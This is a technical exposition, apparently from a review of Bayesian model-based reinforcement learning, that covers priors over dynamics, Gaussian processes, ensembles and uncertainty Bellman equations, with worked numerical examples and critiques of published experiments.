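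Setting every parameter to 0.01 raises the estimate to 91% after only ten moves. It also changes what the posterior implies about an action that the robot has never tried. Both priors give each cell a mean probability of 1/100, but they differ in how much they leave open about the value of the next state. If the values of the cells are fixed and have variance $\sigma_V^2$ across the grid, then

$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s')\right) = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{1 + \sum_{s'} \alpha_{s'}}$$

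where $\alpha_{s'}$ are the prior parameters. If the values have a standard deviation of 10, the expected value of the next state has a standard deviation of 7.1 with the small parameters and only 1.0 with the parameters of 1. A prior that looks noncommittal about the probabilities is therefore nearly certain about the value, because almost every draw spreads the robot thinly over the whole grid.

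Dearden and colleagues suggest a sparse prior due to Friedman and Singer, which adds a distribution over the number of possible next states. Its predictions are close to those of a Dirichlet over the observed next states, with some probability left for new ones. *OPSRL-SSP* (2026) allows parameters of exactly zero. A next state with a zero parameter has zero probability in every sampled model until the agent observes that transition. This removes impossible jumps across the grid, but it also rules out any accident the agent has not yet observed.

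### Gaussian processes

A robot with continuous positions never returns to exactly the same state, so it can't learn the dynamics by counting transitions from each state and must apply what it learns in one state to nearby ones. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. In *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026), the inputs are state-action pairs, and each component of the dynamics is an independent draw from such a prior. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) follows PILCO in predicting the change from one state to the next rather than the next state itself.

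The kernel $k(x, x')$ gives the prior covariance between the function's values at two inputs. A common choice is

$$k(x, x') = \alpha^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x - x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the prior standard deviation and the length scale $\ell$ determines how quickly the function can vary. With a prior mean of zero, the posterior mean and variance at a new input $x$ are

$$m(x) = \mathbf{k}^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} \mathbf{y}, \qquad v(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} \mathbf{k}$$

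Here $\mathbf{y}$ lists the observed outputs, $K$ holds the kernel values between the observed inputs, $\mathbf{k}$ holds those between $x$ and the observed inputs, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance.

A trolley on an uneven track gains speed in some places and loses it in others. The prior standard deviation of the change in speed per step is 1 metre per second, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The agent has observed a single gain of 0.8 at one point on the track. The posterior mean and standard deviation of the gain elsewhere depend strongly on the length scale.

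| Distance from the observation | Length scale 1 m | Length scale 3 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.79 ± 0.10 | 0.79 ± 0.10 |
| 1 m | 0.48 ± 0.80 | 0.75 ± 0.34 |
| 3 m | 0.01 ± 1.00 | 0.48 ± 0.80 |

Far from the data, a Gaussian process's predicted mean returns to the prior mean, and its standard deviation returns to its prior level. If the prior mean for the change in state is zero, the model's mean prediction in unexplored regions is that the state stays the same. The kernel encodes most of the prior assumptions about the dynamics, and *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends using it to build in knowledge of the environment's physics.

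The formula for $v(x)$ does not contain $\mathbf{y}$, so once the kernel and the noise level are fixed, the uncertainty depends on where the agent has been, and surprising outcomes do not widen it. In practice, people usually choose the kernel's parameters to make the observed data as probable as possible, then treat them as known. The variance therefore measures epistemic uncertainty only if the fitted assumptions hold, as *GP--RL--MPC* (2026) cautions about a Gaussian process for values. One observation on the track is not enough to determine which column of the table is right.

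Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011), in *PILCO*, used a Gaussian process model of the dynamics to learn control tasks from scratch in a few trials. But smoothness is a poor assumption for a robot whose foot hits the ground, because the dynamics change abruptly on contact. Exact inference also requires a lot of computation. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that adding the $t$-th observation to a Gaussian process for values takes computation of order $t^2$. The same algebra applies to dynamics, so the total for $n$ observations grows as $n^3$. A robot that records 50 transitions a second has 10,000 of them after 200 seconds, and the kernel matrix $K$ then has 100 million entries.

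### Bayesian neural networks and last layers

Neural networks cope better with large datasets and abrupt changes. A Bayesian neural network has a prior over its weights $\theta$, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta) \prod_n p(s'_n \mid s_n, a_n, \theta)$$

Each draw of the weights from the posterior is a complete dynamics model, but the draws are hard to obtain. In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) say that exact inference is typically infeasible for the dynamics models of interest. Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores the posterior by a long random walk, becomes inefficient for large networks. Variational methods fit a simpler distribution, such as a normal, to the posterior and can miss much of its shape.

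The prior is also hard to interpret. A length scale of one metre has a plain meaning, but nobody can tell by looking at a normal distribution over a million weights what it implies about an unvisited state.

Last-layer methods treat most of the network as fixed and put a distribution only on the final weights. Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, write the model as

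$$s_{t+1} = s_t + W^\top \phi_\theta(s_t) + \nu_t$$

where $\phi_\theta$ is the network up to its last layer, $W$ holds the final weights and $\nu_t$ is noise. Actions can enter as extra inputs. With the features $\phi_\theta$ fixed, this is Bayesian linear regression. If the weights for one component of the state have posterior covariance $\Sigma_w$, the epistemic variance of that component's prediction is $\phi_\theta(s)^\top \Sigma_w\, \phi_\theta(s)$.

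The variance depends on the state only through its features. If a network trained on level floors gives a staircase the same features as a floor, the predicted uncertainty on the stairs will be just as small. The method takes little compute, but it leaves out uncertainty about the features themselves.

Brunzema and colleagues change how the distribution over $W$ is fitted. They choose a normal distribution $q$ to minimise

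$$\mathbb{E}_{q(W)}\left[\sum_n \ell(W, \tau_n)\right] + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where $\tau_n$ are segments of observed trajectories, $\ell$ is a loss, and the second term measures how far $q$ is from the prior $p$. If $\ell$ is the negative log-likelihood and $\lambda = 1$, this is the standard variational approximation to the Bayesian posterior. Doubling $\lambda$ has the same effect as counting each observation as half an observation. Other losses can score a whole simulated trajectory and penalise large errors less severely than the likelihood does.

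Training on one-step likelihoods inflated the noise estimate in a system that moves quickly in some regions and slowly in others, which was a good reason to depart from them. About 82% of the regularly timed samples came from the slow regions. The network fitted the fast regions badly, and its errors there were counted as randomness in the environment.

Across 18 simulated systems, every multi-step loss that gave stable training did better overall than the one-step loss. On recordings from a balancing one-wheeled robot, training with a loss on whole rollouts doubled the median squared error of one-step predictions, from 0.005 to 0.010, but cut the median error after 100 steps from 0.37 to 0.02.

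Brunzema and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting distribution no longer approximates the ordinary posterior. Its width depends on $\lambda$, which they recommend tuning on held-out data when coverage matters. Tuning may be a sensible way to get useful intervals, but their width then depends on the tuning procedure as well as the prior and data. The experiments compared training losses for one architecture, so they do not show whether last layers work better than Gaussian processes or ensembles.

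### Ensembles of probabilistic networks

An ensemble avoids inference over weights by training several ordinary networks. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, trained five. Each network outputs a mean $\mu_\theta(s,a)$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_\theta(s,a)$ for the next state, and training minimises

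$$\sum_n \left(\mu_\theta - s'_n\right)^\top \Sigma_\theta^{-1} \left(\mu_\theta - s'_n\right) + \log\det \Sigma_\theta$$

with $\mu_\theta$ and $\Sigma_\theta$ evaluated at $(s_n, a_n)$. This is the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution, apart from constants. The quadratic term penalises a variance that is too small for the errors, and the logarithm penalises one that is too large. For a single number the best variance is the average squared error, so each network can learn that some states are noisier than others. That is aleatoric uncertainty, and one network gives no measure of the epistemic part.

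Chua and colleagues estimate epistemic uncertainty from the differences between the networks. Each network has its own bootstrapped dataset of $N$ transitions, drawn at random with replacement from the $N$ recorded ones. On average, a dataset leaves out about 37% of the original transitions. Each network usually also starts from different random weights, so training produces different functions. Where data are dense, the networks must make similar predictions to fit them. Elsewhere their predictions can differ, but the loss does not ensure that they do. Chua and colleagues warn that, far from the data, the variance each network outputs is arbitrary and can disrupt planning.

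Randomised prior functions, which Osband and colleagues proposed for reinforcement learning in 2018, are meant to keep the networks apart where there are no data. The idea is easiest to see with one unknown number $x$, a normal prior with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, and one observation $y$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$. For each member $b$, draw $\tilde{x}_b$ from the prior, add fresh noise $\epsilon_b$ to the observation, and solve

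$$x_b = \arg\min_x \frac{(y + \epsilon_b - x)^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{(x - \tilde{x}_b)^2}{\tau^2}$$

The solution is a weighted average of $y + \epsilon_b$ and $\tilde{x}_b$. Over many members, it has mean $\tau^2 y/(\tau^2 + \sigma^2)$ and variance $\tau^2\sigma^2/(\tau^2 + \sigma^2)$, the same as the posterior. For the trolley at the observed point, this gives 0.79 ± 0.10 again. With no observation, each member keeps its draw from the prior.

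With neural networks, each ensemble member is the sum of a trainable network and a second network whose random weights never change. Training makes the trainable part compensate for the random part near the data, but far from the data the random parts keep the members different. The ensemble matches the posterior exactly for linear models with normal noise. For deep networks, the match is a useful analogy. Fellows and colleagues use such an ensemble as their approximate posterior.

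### The argument that an ensemble is an approximate posterior

Draws from a posterior can represent it. An ensemble is a set of complete models that fit the data, so it has the same form as a set of draws, but five members are very few. Five draws give a noisy estimate of the spread in values, and they differ from their average in at most four independent directions. If the friction in each of a robot's 20 joints is uncertain, all five members agree exactly on some weighted sums of the 20 friction values, whatever the data. Chua and colleagues found five members sufficient in all their experiments, but those experiments tested control, and an agent can choose good actions even if it represents its uncertainty poorly.

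Adding members to an ensemble would help if they were draws from the posterior, but that requires a prior, and an ordinary bootstrapped ensemble has no explicit one. Suppose the workshop's owner had seen 14 quiet nights and no breakdown. Every bootstrapped dataset would then contain 14 quiet nights, so every member would estimate a breakdown rate of zero, however many members there were. With the uniform prior, the posterior mean is 6%, and there is a 5% chance that the true rate is above 18%. A network's architecture and initial weights can act as an implicit prior because they influence its predictions away from the data, but nobody chose them to express a belief about the environment. Randomised prior functions handle this problem better, since someone can at least inspect the random functions and adjust their scale.

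The argument also holds only if the members disagree because the data don't determine the dynamics. Networks can disagree for other reasons, such as the order of the training data or when training stopped. They can also agree when the data don't justify it. Kaur (2025), in *Entropy-Regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, cites evidence that ensembles become less diverse as their networks get larger, and describes how members can collapse to similar predictions. Under a fixed prior over functions, enlarging the network should not by itself reduce the uncertainty. Forcing the members to differ is not a simple fix, because it can make their predictions worse.

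Kaur compared ordinary ensembles with several methods that push the members apart as they move towards the posterior. On a standard set of small photographs, the ordinary ensemble classified 85.9% correctly and the other methods between 83.8% and 86.0%. A better Bayesian justification made little difference to accuracy, though accuracy is weak evidence of whether the spread among members is right.

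I would not call an ordinary ensemble a posterior on this evidence.

An ensemble represents belief about the dynamics as a set of plausible models. The spread of their predictions may not match their errors, so how well the two match has to be measured, including when the members share layers.

### Independent and shared beliefs

Dearden and colleagues say that a belief has parameter independence if it is a product of factors, one for each state-action pair. They prove that Bayes' rule preserves this form, so learning splits into a separate small problem for each pair.

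The drawback of independent Dirichlet distributions is that learning about one state-action pair doesn't change the agent's beliefs about any other. If a robot's wheels slip on 20% of moves everywhere on a grid of 100 cells with four directions, the agent has to learn the slip rate separately for each of the 400 pairs. *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions* (2012) calls independence a strong assumption and attributes its popularity to the simple calculations it allows.

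The usual remedy for tables is parameter tying, in which a group of state-action pairs shares one set of probabilities and pools its counts. Someone normally has to choose the groups by hand, though some methods put a prior on the grouping and learn it from the data. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that groups too coarse to be strictly correct may still be preferable, because the reduction in variance can outweigh the added bias. Gaussian processes and neural networks need no groups, because the kernel or the weights already link the predictions for different states.

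Long-run uncertainty is harder to calculate when beliefs about the transitions out of different states are correlated. In *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) assume that these transition probabilities are independent, which they say holds naturally for tables without generalisation. If trajectories also never visit a state twice, uncertainty about a transition is uncorrelated with uncertainty about the next state's value, so one can add up local variances along the trajectory.

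A robot has to cross a row of 25 cells. The time to cross a cell varies around an unknown average with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and the robot has timed four crossings of each cell. If it starts with a broad prior and holds independent beliefs about the cells, the average for each cell is uncertain by 1 second. The errors partly cancel, so the expected total is uncertain by $\sqrt{25} \times 1 = 5$ seconds. If the robot knows that all cells have the same average, it can pool its 100 timings, which reduces the uncertainty per cell to 0.2 seconds. But the error is then the same in every cell, so the expected total is also uncertain by $25 \times 0.2 = 5$ seconds.

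Mixing the two approaches gives the wrong answer. Taking the 0.2 seconds from the pooled model but adding the variances as if the cells were independent gives $\sqrt{25} \times 0.2 = 1$ second, which is five times too small. The same error can occur when a program puts local variances from a neural network into a recursion derived for tables.

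## Computing the variance of values by recursion

An uncertainty Bellman equation (UBE) is meant to give the variance of a policy's value, or at least an upper bound on it, without sampling and solving many whole models. It treats the agent's uncertainty about each transition as a reward and adds up these rewards over the states that the policy is expected to visit. The versions that need the least computation solve only two Bellman equations, one for the mean values and one for the variances. But the guarantee depends on two assumptions that rarely hold together, and without them the supposed upper bound can be several times smaller than the variance.

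### Adding variances

In *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017) proposed the recursion to guide exploration. They motivated it with a choice between two actions, each tried $n$ times. One action leads to a single reward whose noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The other leads down a corridor of $H$ rooms, each with its own reward whose noise has variance $\sigma^2/H$. For both actions, the agent's uncertainty about the expected total reward has variance $\sigma^2/n$.

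Many earlier exploration methods gave each room a bonus proportional to the standard deviation of its estimated reward. Adding $H$ bonuses of $\sigma/\sqrt{Hn}$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{H/n}$, which is too large by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$, or about 3.2 for ten rooms. O'Donoghue and colleagues ran 500 simulations of a ten-room corridor in which the single reward was the better choice. An agent that added variances discovered this much sooner than one that added standard deviations.

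Discounting multiplies an error $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, and therefore its variance by $\gamma^{2t}$. *Mind Dreamer* (2026) uses this argument to justify a squared discount in its recursion, and states that the errors at different steps must be independent for it to hold. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the squared discount is about 0.98, so variance accumulates over an effective horizon of about 50 steps instead of 100.

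To keep the notation short, suppose that the rewards are known and the policy chooses one action in each state, so that $P(s' \mid s)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$. The recursion is then

$$U(s) = \gamma^2\left[\ell(s) + \sum_{s'} \hat{P}(s' \mid s)\, U(s')\right]$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the posterior-mean model and the local term $\ell(s)$ measures how much uncertainty the transitions out of $s$ contribute. This is an ordinary Bellman equation for an artificial MDP with rewards $\gamma^2\ell(s)$ and discount factor $\gamma^2$, so any method that computes values can also compute $U$.

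### Three local terms

Three groups of researchers have used this recursion with different local terms. All of them make the same two assumptions:

- The transition probabilities out of different states are independent under the posterior.
- No trajectory visits a state twice, in any environment that the posterior allows.

O'Donoghue and colleagues use

$$\nu(s) = Q_{\max}^2 \sum_{s'} \frac{\operatorname{Var}\left[P(s' \mid s)\right]}{\hat{P}(s' \mid s)}$$

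where $Q_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value that any policy could have. If the rewards are unknown too, the variance of the mean reward is an extra term. With a Dirichlet prior, the sum is at most the number of possible next states divided by the number of visits to $s$, so a table of counts is enough to bound it. The price is that every next state is treated as if its value were as extreme as possible. A robot that might slip into either of two equally good cells gets a large local term, although its value does not depend on which cell it reaches.

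Zhou, Li and Wang (2019), in *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Estimated Uncertainty and Conservative Policy Optimization*, replace $Q_{\max}$ with the mean values $\bar{V}$ of the next states:

$$w(s) = \operatorname{Var}_P\left[\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,\bar{V}(s')\right]$$

For the slipping robot this is correctly zero. They prove that the resulting bound is never looser than the original. In their algorithm, POMBU, each network in an ensemble predicts the next state at every step of a rollout. The local term is the variance of the predicted values across the networks, and the algorithm sums these terms backwards from the end of the rollout. With a trained value network, this calculation took about 1.4 minutes in total, compared with around 12 hours for a training run.

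Luis and colleagues proved that a different local term makes the recursion exact:

$$u(s) = \operatorname{Var}_{s' \sim \hat{P}}\left[\bar{V}(s')\right] - \mathbb{E}_P\left[\operatorname{Var}_{s' \sim P}\left[V^{P}(s')\right]\right]$$

The variance on the left is the variance of the next state's mean value when the next state is drawn from the posterior-mean model. It mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The term on the right is the aleatoric part, computed for each environment from that environment's own values and then averaged over environments.

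### Deriving the exact recursion

The derivation needs little more than the law of total variance. Since the reward is known, all the uncertainty about $V(s)$ comes from the expected value of the next state:

$$\operatorname{Var}\left[V(s)\right] = \gamma^2 \operatorname{Var}\left[\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, V(s')\right]$$

Now suppose that somebody revealed the true transition probabilities out of $s$. Under the two assumptions, this would tell the agent nothing about the values of the next states, because no trajectory from them returns to $s$ and the transitions elsewhere are independent. The variance therefore splits into two parts:

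$$\operatorname{Var}\left[\sum_{s'} P\,V\right] = w(s) + \mathbb{E}_P\left[\operatorname{Var}\left[\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,V(s') \,\middle|\, P(\cdot \mid s)\right]\right]$$

The part that revealing the probabilities would remove is $w(s)$. What remains is uncertainty about the next states' values. Write $e(s') = V(s') - \bar{V}(s')$ for the error in a next state's mean value. The square of an average equals the average of the squares minus the variance, so

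$$\left(\sum_{s'} P\,e\right)^2 = \sum_{s'} P\,e^2 - \operatorname{Var}_{s' \sim P}\left[e(s')\right]$$

Taking expectations and using independence once more turns the sum on the right into $\sum_{s'} \hat{P}(s' \mid s) \operatorname{Var}[V(s')]$. Putting the pieces together gives

$$\operatorname{Var}\left[V(s)\right] = \gamma^2\left[w(s) - g(s) + \sum_{s'} \hat{P}(s' \mid s) \operatorname{Var}\left[V(s')\right]\right], \qquad g(s) = \mathbb{E}_P\left[\operatorname{Var}_{s' \sim P}\left[e(s')\right]\right]$$

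Zhou and colleagues leave out $g(s)$. Because it is an average of variances, it cannot be negative, and omitting it gives an upper bound.

To see that $w - g$ is the local term of Luis and colleagues, substitute $V = \bar{V} + e$ into $\operatorname{Var}_{s' \sim P}[V(s')]$. The covariance between $\bar{V}$ and $e$ averages to zero, which leaves

$$g(s) = \mathbb{E}_P\left[\operatorname{Var}_{s' \sim P}\left[V^P(s')\right] - \operatorname{Var}_{s' \sim P}\left[\bar{V}(s')\right]\right]$$

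The gap between the two local terms is thus an average difference in aleatoric variance. This difference is the variance of the next state's value when each environment uses its own values, minus the variance when all of them use the mean values. The gap is zero if the next states' values are certain, or if the policy leads from $s$ to a single next state in every environment in the posterior. The bound of Zhou and colleagues is already exact when the environment and the policy are both deterministic.

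The gap term in the exact recursion depends on how the values of the next states vary together, which is not known in advance. Luis and colleagues estimate it by sampling $N$ models and solving each of them, so they need $N + 2$ Bellman solutions. Taking the variance of the $N$ sampled values directly needs $N + 1$ and requires neither assumption. Any advantage of the exact recursion over plain sampling must therefore come from less sampling noise when $N$ is small.

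### A chain with a negative local term

Luis and colleagues illustrate the difference with a short chain that satisfies both assumptions. From the start state, the agent moves to a middle state with probability $\delta$ and otherwise to a dead end with no reward. From the middle state, it reaches a goal worth 100 with probability $\beta$, and otherwise the episode ends with no reward. Rewards are not discounted. Under the posterior, $\delta$ is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.7, and $\beta$ is independently equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.5.

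The value of the middle state is 40 or 50, so its mean is 45 and its variance is 25. The value of the start state is $100\,\delta\beta$, which is 24, 28, 30 or 35 with equal probability. These four values have a variance of 15.7, which a recursion should reproduce. The original bound in the table uses $Q_{\max} = 100$.

| | Local term, start | Local term, middle | Variance at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
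| Original bound | 109.9 | 101.0 | 175.5 |
| Tighter bound | 5.1 | 25.0 | 21.3 |
| Exact recursion | −0.6 | 25.0 | 15.7 |

For the tighter bound, the local term at the start is the variance of $\delta$ times the squared mean value of the middle state, $0.0025 \times 45^2 = 5.1$. The agent reaches the middle state with mean probability 0.65, which adds $0.65 \times 25 = 16.25$. The total is 21.3, about 36% too high, while the original bound is eleven times too high.

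The local term can be negative because it also corrects for excess variance that the recursion passes on from later states. The value of the start is a fraction $\delta$ of the value of the middle state, so the middle state's variance should be multiplied by $\delta^2$, which is 0.425 on average. Uncertainty about the middle state should therefore contribute $0.425 \times 25 = 10.6$. The recursion instead weights variances by transition probabilities and passes on 16.25, which is 5.6 too much. The start's own uncertainty adds 5.1, less than the excess, so the local term must be −0.6 to make the total correct.

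At the middle state the two later local terms agree, because the agent is certain what the next states are worth.

### When the policy returns to the same state

The unrepaired machine, whose running probability $p$ is either 0.90 or 0.98, breaks the second assumption. The variance of $p$ is 0.0016 and the posterior-mean model gives a value of 14.4, so the local term of Zhou and colleagues is $0.0016 \times 14.4^2 = 0.332$. Their recursion becomes

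$$U = 0.99^2\left[0.332 + 0.94\,U\right]$$

The solution is 4.14, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.0. The supposed upper bound is about one sixth of the true standard deviation, 12.2.

The exact recursion does even worse. Its gap term, computed as if the assumptions held, is $U$ times the mean of $p(1-p)$. Subtracting it lowers the factor from 0.94 to 0.8852, the mean of $p^2$, which reduces the variance to 2.46 and the standard deviation to 1.6.

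Both calculations would be correct if the machine's $p$ were drawn afresh from the posterior at every step. The draws would then be independent, so the errors would largely cancel over the machine's life. But if the real machine is of the weak make, it is weak at every step, so the buyer's error repeats.

The series expansion of Mannor and colleagues shows how large this effect is. Their variance formula squares the expected discounted number of visits to a state, because an error about that state counts on every visit. For the machine, this gives $14.4^2$, about 208. The recursion instead sums the expected visits using the squared discount factor, which gives 12.7. Multiplying these by the same quantity, 0.326, gives variances of 68 and 4.1.

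More data would not fix the problem. Once the posterior is narrow enough around $p = 0.94$ for the expansion to be accurate, the true variance and the bound shrink together, and the true standard deviation stays about four times the bound.

The failure can also occur when the discount factor is not close to 1. In the repaired workshop, where $\gamma = 0.8$ and the owner has seen 14 nights, the recursion of Zhou and colleagues gives a standard deviation of 0.20 for the value of a working machine, while the correct figure is about 0.5.

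In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) call the two cases "static", where nature draws the transition probabilities once and keeps them, and "resampled", where it draws them again at each step. Their introductory example has the same structure as the machine, but $p$ is uniform between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the standard deviation of its value is 8.9 in the static case and 0.7 in the resampled case.

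The distinction also affects how hard planning is. Finding the policy with the best average value over several candidate environments is NP-hard if the probabilities are static, meaning that no efficient general method is known, but dynamic programming solves the problem efficiently if they are resampled. Zhou and colleagues point out that their independence assumption matches the way some algorithms choose a new ensemble member at every step of a rollout, but the environment itself does not change between steps.

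O'Donoghue and colleagues call the assumption that no trajectory revisits a state common, and they suggest a standard way to satisfy it. A problem of $H$ steps can be "unrolled" by replacing each state with $H$ copies, one for each step. "Running on day 1" and "running on day 2" are then different states, and no trajectory visits either twice. Luis and colleagues describe the assumption as non-restrictive.

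Unrolling gives an equivalent problem in any one environment, but it does not preserve independence between states. All the copies share the same unknown $p$, so learning about one changes the agent's beliefs about the rest. An agent could restore independence by learning a separate probability for each day from that day's data alone, but in an environment whose dynamics don't change over time, this would throw away most of what it knows. When a policy returns to states with uncertain transitions in such an environment, at least one of the assumptions fails.

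The original bound still holds for the machine. With $Q_{\max} = 100$, it gives a standard deviation of about 60, nearly five times the correct value of 12.2. Its proof does not cover states that recur, so it holds here only because it is so loose.

A recursion also limits which summaries of the value distribution one can optimise. Benyamine and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, dynamic programming works only for the average, the worst case and the best case, so it cannot be used to optimise a quantile of the value.

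### Experiments on grids

Luis and colleagues tested the exact recursion on two grid problems in which the agent has to explore. At the start of each episode, the agent picked the policy with the highest sum of mean value and estimated standard deviation, so better estimates should have led it to the reward sooner. They compared four agents:

- one that used the exact recursion
- one that used the recursion of Zhou and colleagues
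- one that used the variance of the values in five sampled models
- one that made no variance estimate, and instead drew a single model from the posterior and followed the best policy for it

In DeepSea, a square grid, the agent drops one row at every step and chooses to move left or right. Each move to the right carries a small penalty, and the only positive reward is in the bottom right corner, so the agent must take the penalty all the way down before it learns that moving right is worthwhile. Over 1,000 episodes and five random seeds, the agent that used the exact recursion lost the least reward at every grid size. All three agents that used a variance learned faster than the one that followed a single sampled model.

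The other problem has seven connected rooms with 181 cells in total. The agent moves as intended 95% of the time, and the large reward is in the rightmost room. An episode lasts 40 steps, and the agent can revisit cells. The exact recursion again lost the least reward over 5,000 episodes and ten seeds.

Neither experiment satisfied the assumptions. DeepSea itself has no cycles, but the sampled models did, because Luis and colleagues used a Dirichlet prior that let any cell follow any other. Cycles combined with negative local terms could make the computed variance negative, so they raised any local term below a minimum to that minimum, which was −0.05 in DeepSea and zero in the seven rooms. A minimum of zero makes the recursion inexact even where the assumptions hold.

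The results also do not show that the recursion estimated the variance accurately. In the seven rooms, the variance across the sampled models was larger than both recursive estimates, and Luis and colleagues attribute the slow learning of the agent that used it to this larger variance. But each sampled model keeps the same transition probabilities for the whole calculation, so errors in those probabilities repeat and affect its value. The machine example suggests that the larger estimate may have been more accurate. An agent can explore more efficiently with a variance that is too small if the correct variance would make it spend too long on unpromising parts of the grid.

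One result in DeepSea supports the recursion over plain sampling. The recursion worked well with as few as two sampled models, while the agent that used the sampled variance improved as the number of models grew. Luis and colleagues suggest that the local terms are less sensitive to the number of samples than the variance of the values is.

### Learning the recursion with neural networks

When there are too many states for a table, a neural network can learn $U$ the same way another network learns values. O'Donoghue and colleagues did this for 57 Atari games without a dynamics model. They replaced the random exploration of DQN, a standard algorithm, with exploration based on the learned variance. Their best version raised the median score from 79% to 126% of a human expert's. They acknowledge that the theory no longer applies, because game states recur, the policy changes during training,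 the local terms are approximate, and the network does not solve the recursion exactly.

With a learned dynamics model, independence between states also fails. Errors can then add up along a trajectory that never revisits a state, as in the row of 25 cells with pooled timings. With function approximation, the solution of the recursion is therefore neither the exact variance nor a guaranteed upper bound. More training can bring the network closer to this solution, which may still differ from the true variance.

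Luis and colleagues nevertheless tested their exact local term on simulated robots, using an ensemble of five dynamics networks and setting negative values of the term to zero. In one task, the agent had to swing a pendulum upright and got no reward until it was nearly there. Over 75 episodes, ten seeds and three noise levels, the exact recursion had the most consistent results, though an agent that averaged the values over the ensemble was a strong competitor. On three walking tasks the gains were modest, and Luis and colleagues say these results do not support broad claims.

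The local terms caused a practical problem. In a follow-up paper, *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) report that the positive part $w$ was often only about 0.001, which made the network for $U$ hard to train. This term compares the average value function at the next states that the different dynamics networks predict. If those states are close together, or the average value function is flat around them, the term is tiny even when the individual value functions disagree strongly.

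They replaced it in a new algorithm, Q-Uncertainty Soft Actor-Critic (QU-SAC), which works as follows:

1. Train an ensemble of dynamics networks.
2. Train a separate value network, or critic, for each member, using rollouts that follow that member throughout.
3. Take the variance of the critics' estimates for a state and action as the local term.
4. Train another network to solve the recursion with these local terms.
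5. Train the policy to maximise the critics' mean plus $\lambda$ times the resulting standard deviation.

A positive $\lambda$ makes the agent explore, and a negative one makes it cautious.

The new local term is easy to compute, but it changes what $U$ measures. The variance across critics already estimates long-run uncertainty, so summing it along the trajectory counts the same uncertainty many times. If this variance were the same in every state, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ the recursion would multiply it by $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma^2)$, or about 49, and the standard deviation by about 7. Luis and colleagues call the result an upper bound. $U$ is better understood as an exploration bonus or a penalty than as the variance of the value.

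On six simulated control tasks with rare rewards and a penalty for every movement, QU-SAC beat the alternatives in four and had the best overall score after 500 episodes, with five seeds per task. In one of them, another pendulum task, QU-SAC solved the problem consistently, while an agent that directly used the variance across critics solved it in only some runs.

The offline tests used twelve fixed datasets covering three simulated robots, taken from the standard benchmark D4RL. Luis and colleagues also tried a common safeguard against overestimated values, training two critics for each dynamics network and using the lower estimate. The table gives average scores over the twelve datasets, where 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert.

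| Penalty for uncertainty | One critic per model | Lower of two critics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 70.7 |
| Variance across critics | 55.8 | 72.7 |
| QU-SAC's recursion | 70.4 | 70.2 |

With one critic per model, the recursion scored 14.6 points higher than the variance across critics, but about 85% of this gain came from the four datasets for one robot, a one-legged hopper. With the lower of two critics' estimates, the recursion did slightly worse than no penalty. The best competing method in the comparison, CBOP, averaged 79.3.

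All the penalised versions in the table used $\lambda = -1$. Since the recursion produces much larger standard deviations than the critics alone, it also imposed a much larger penalty. Luis and colleagues suspect that this penalty was too strong when combined with the lower of two critics. Testing whether the recursion adds anything beyond a larger penalty would require rerunning the comparison with a $\lambda$ several times larger in magnitude for the plain variance across critics.

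## Computing the whole distribution of values

Even an exact variance does not determine the shape of the value distribution. The unrepaired machine is equally likely to be worth 9.2 (the weak make) or 33.6 (the sturdy make), so its value has a mean of 21.4 and a standard deviation of 12.2. Another machine could have the same mean and standard deviation with a 90% chance of being worth 17.3 and a 10% chance of being worth 57.9. If the buyer needs a machine worth at least 15, the first has a 50% chance of falling short, while the second is certain to be sufficient.

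Answering questions about thresholds and quantiles requires the whole distribution. Solving many sampled models provides it, but Luis and colleagues wanted a recursion that takes less computation. In *Uncertainty Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Luis Goncalves (2025) argues that learning the whole distribution allows a wider range of policy objectives and adds little computation.

### A Bellman equation for value distributions

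To turn the ordinary Bellman equation into a recursion for distributions, Luis and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities out of a state are independent of the next states' values. This follows from the assumptions behind the uncertainty Bellman equation, including the one that no trajectory revisits a state. They then obtain the value-distributional Bellman equation:

$$\mu^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_P\left[(b_{r,P,\gamma})_{\#}\,\mu^{\pi}\right], \qquad b_{r,P,\gamma}(\mathbf{v}) = \mathbf{r} + \gamma P\,\mathbf{v}$$

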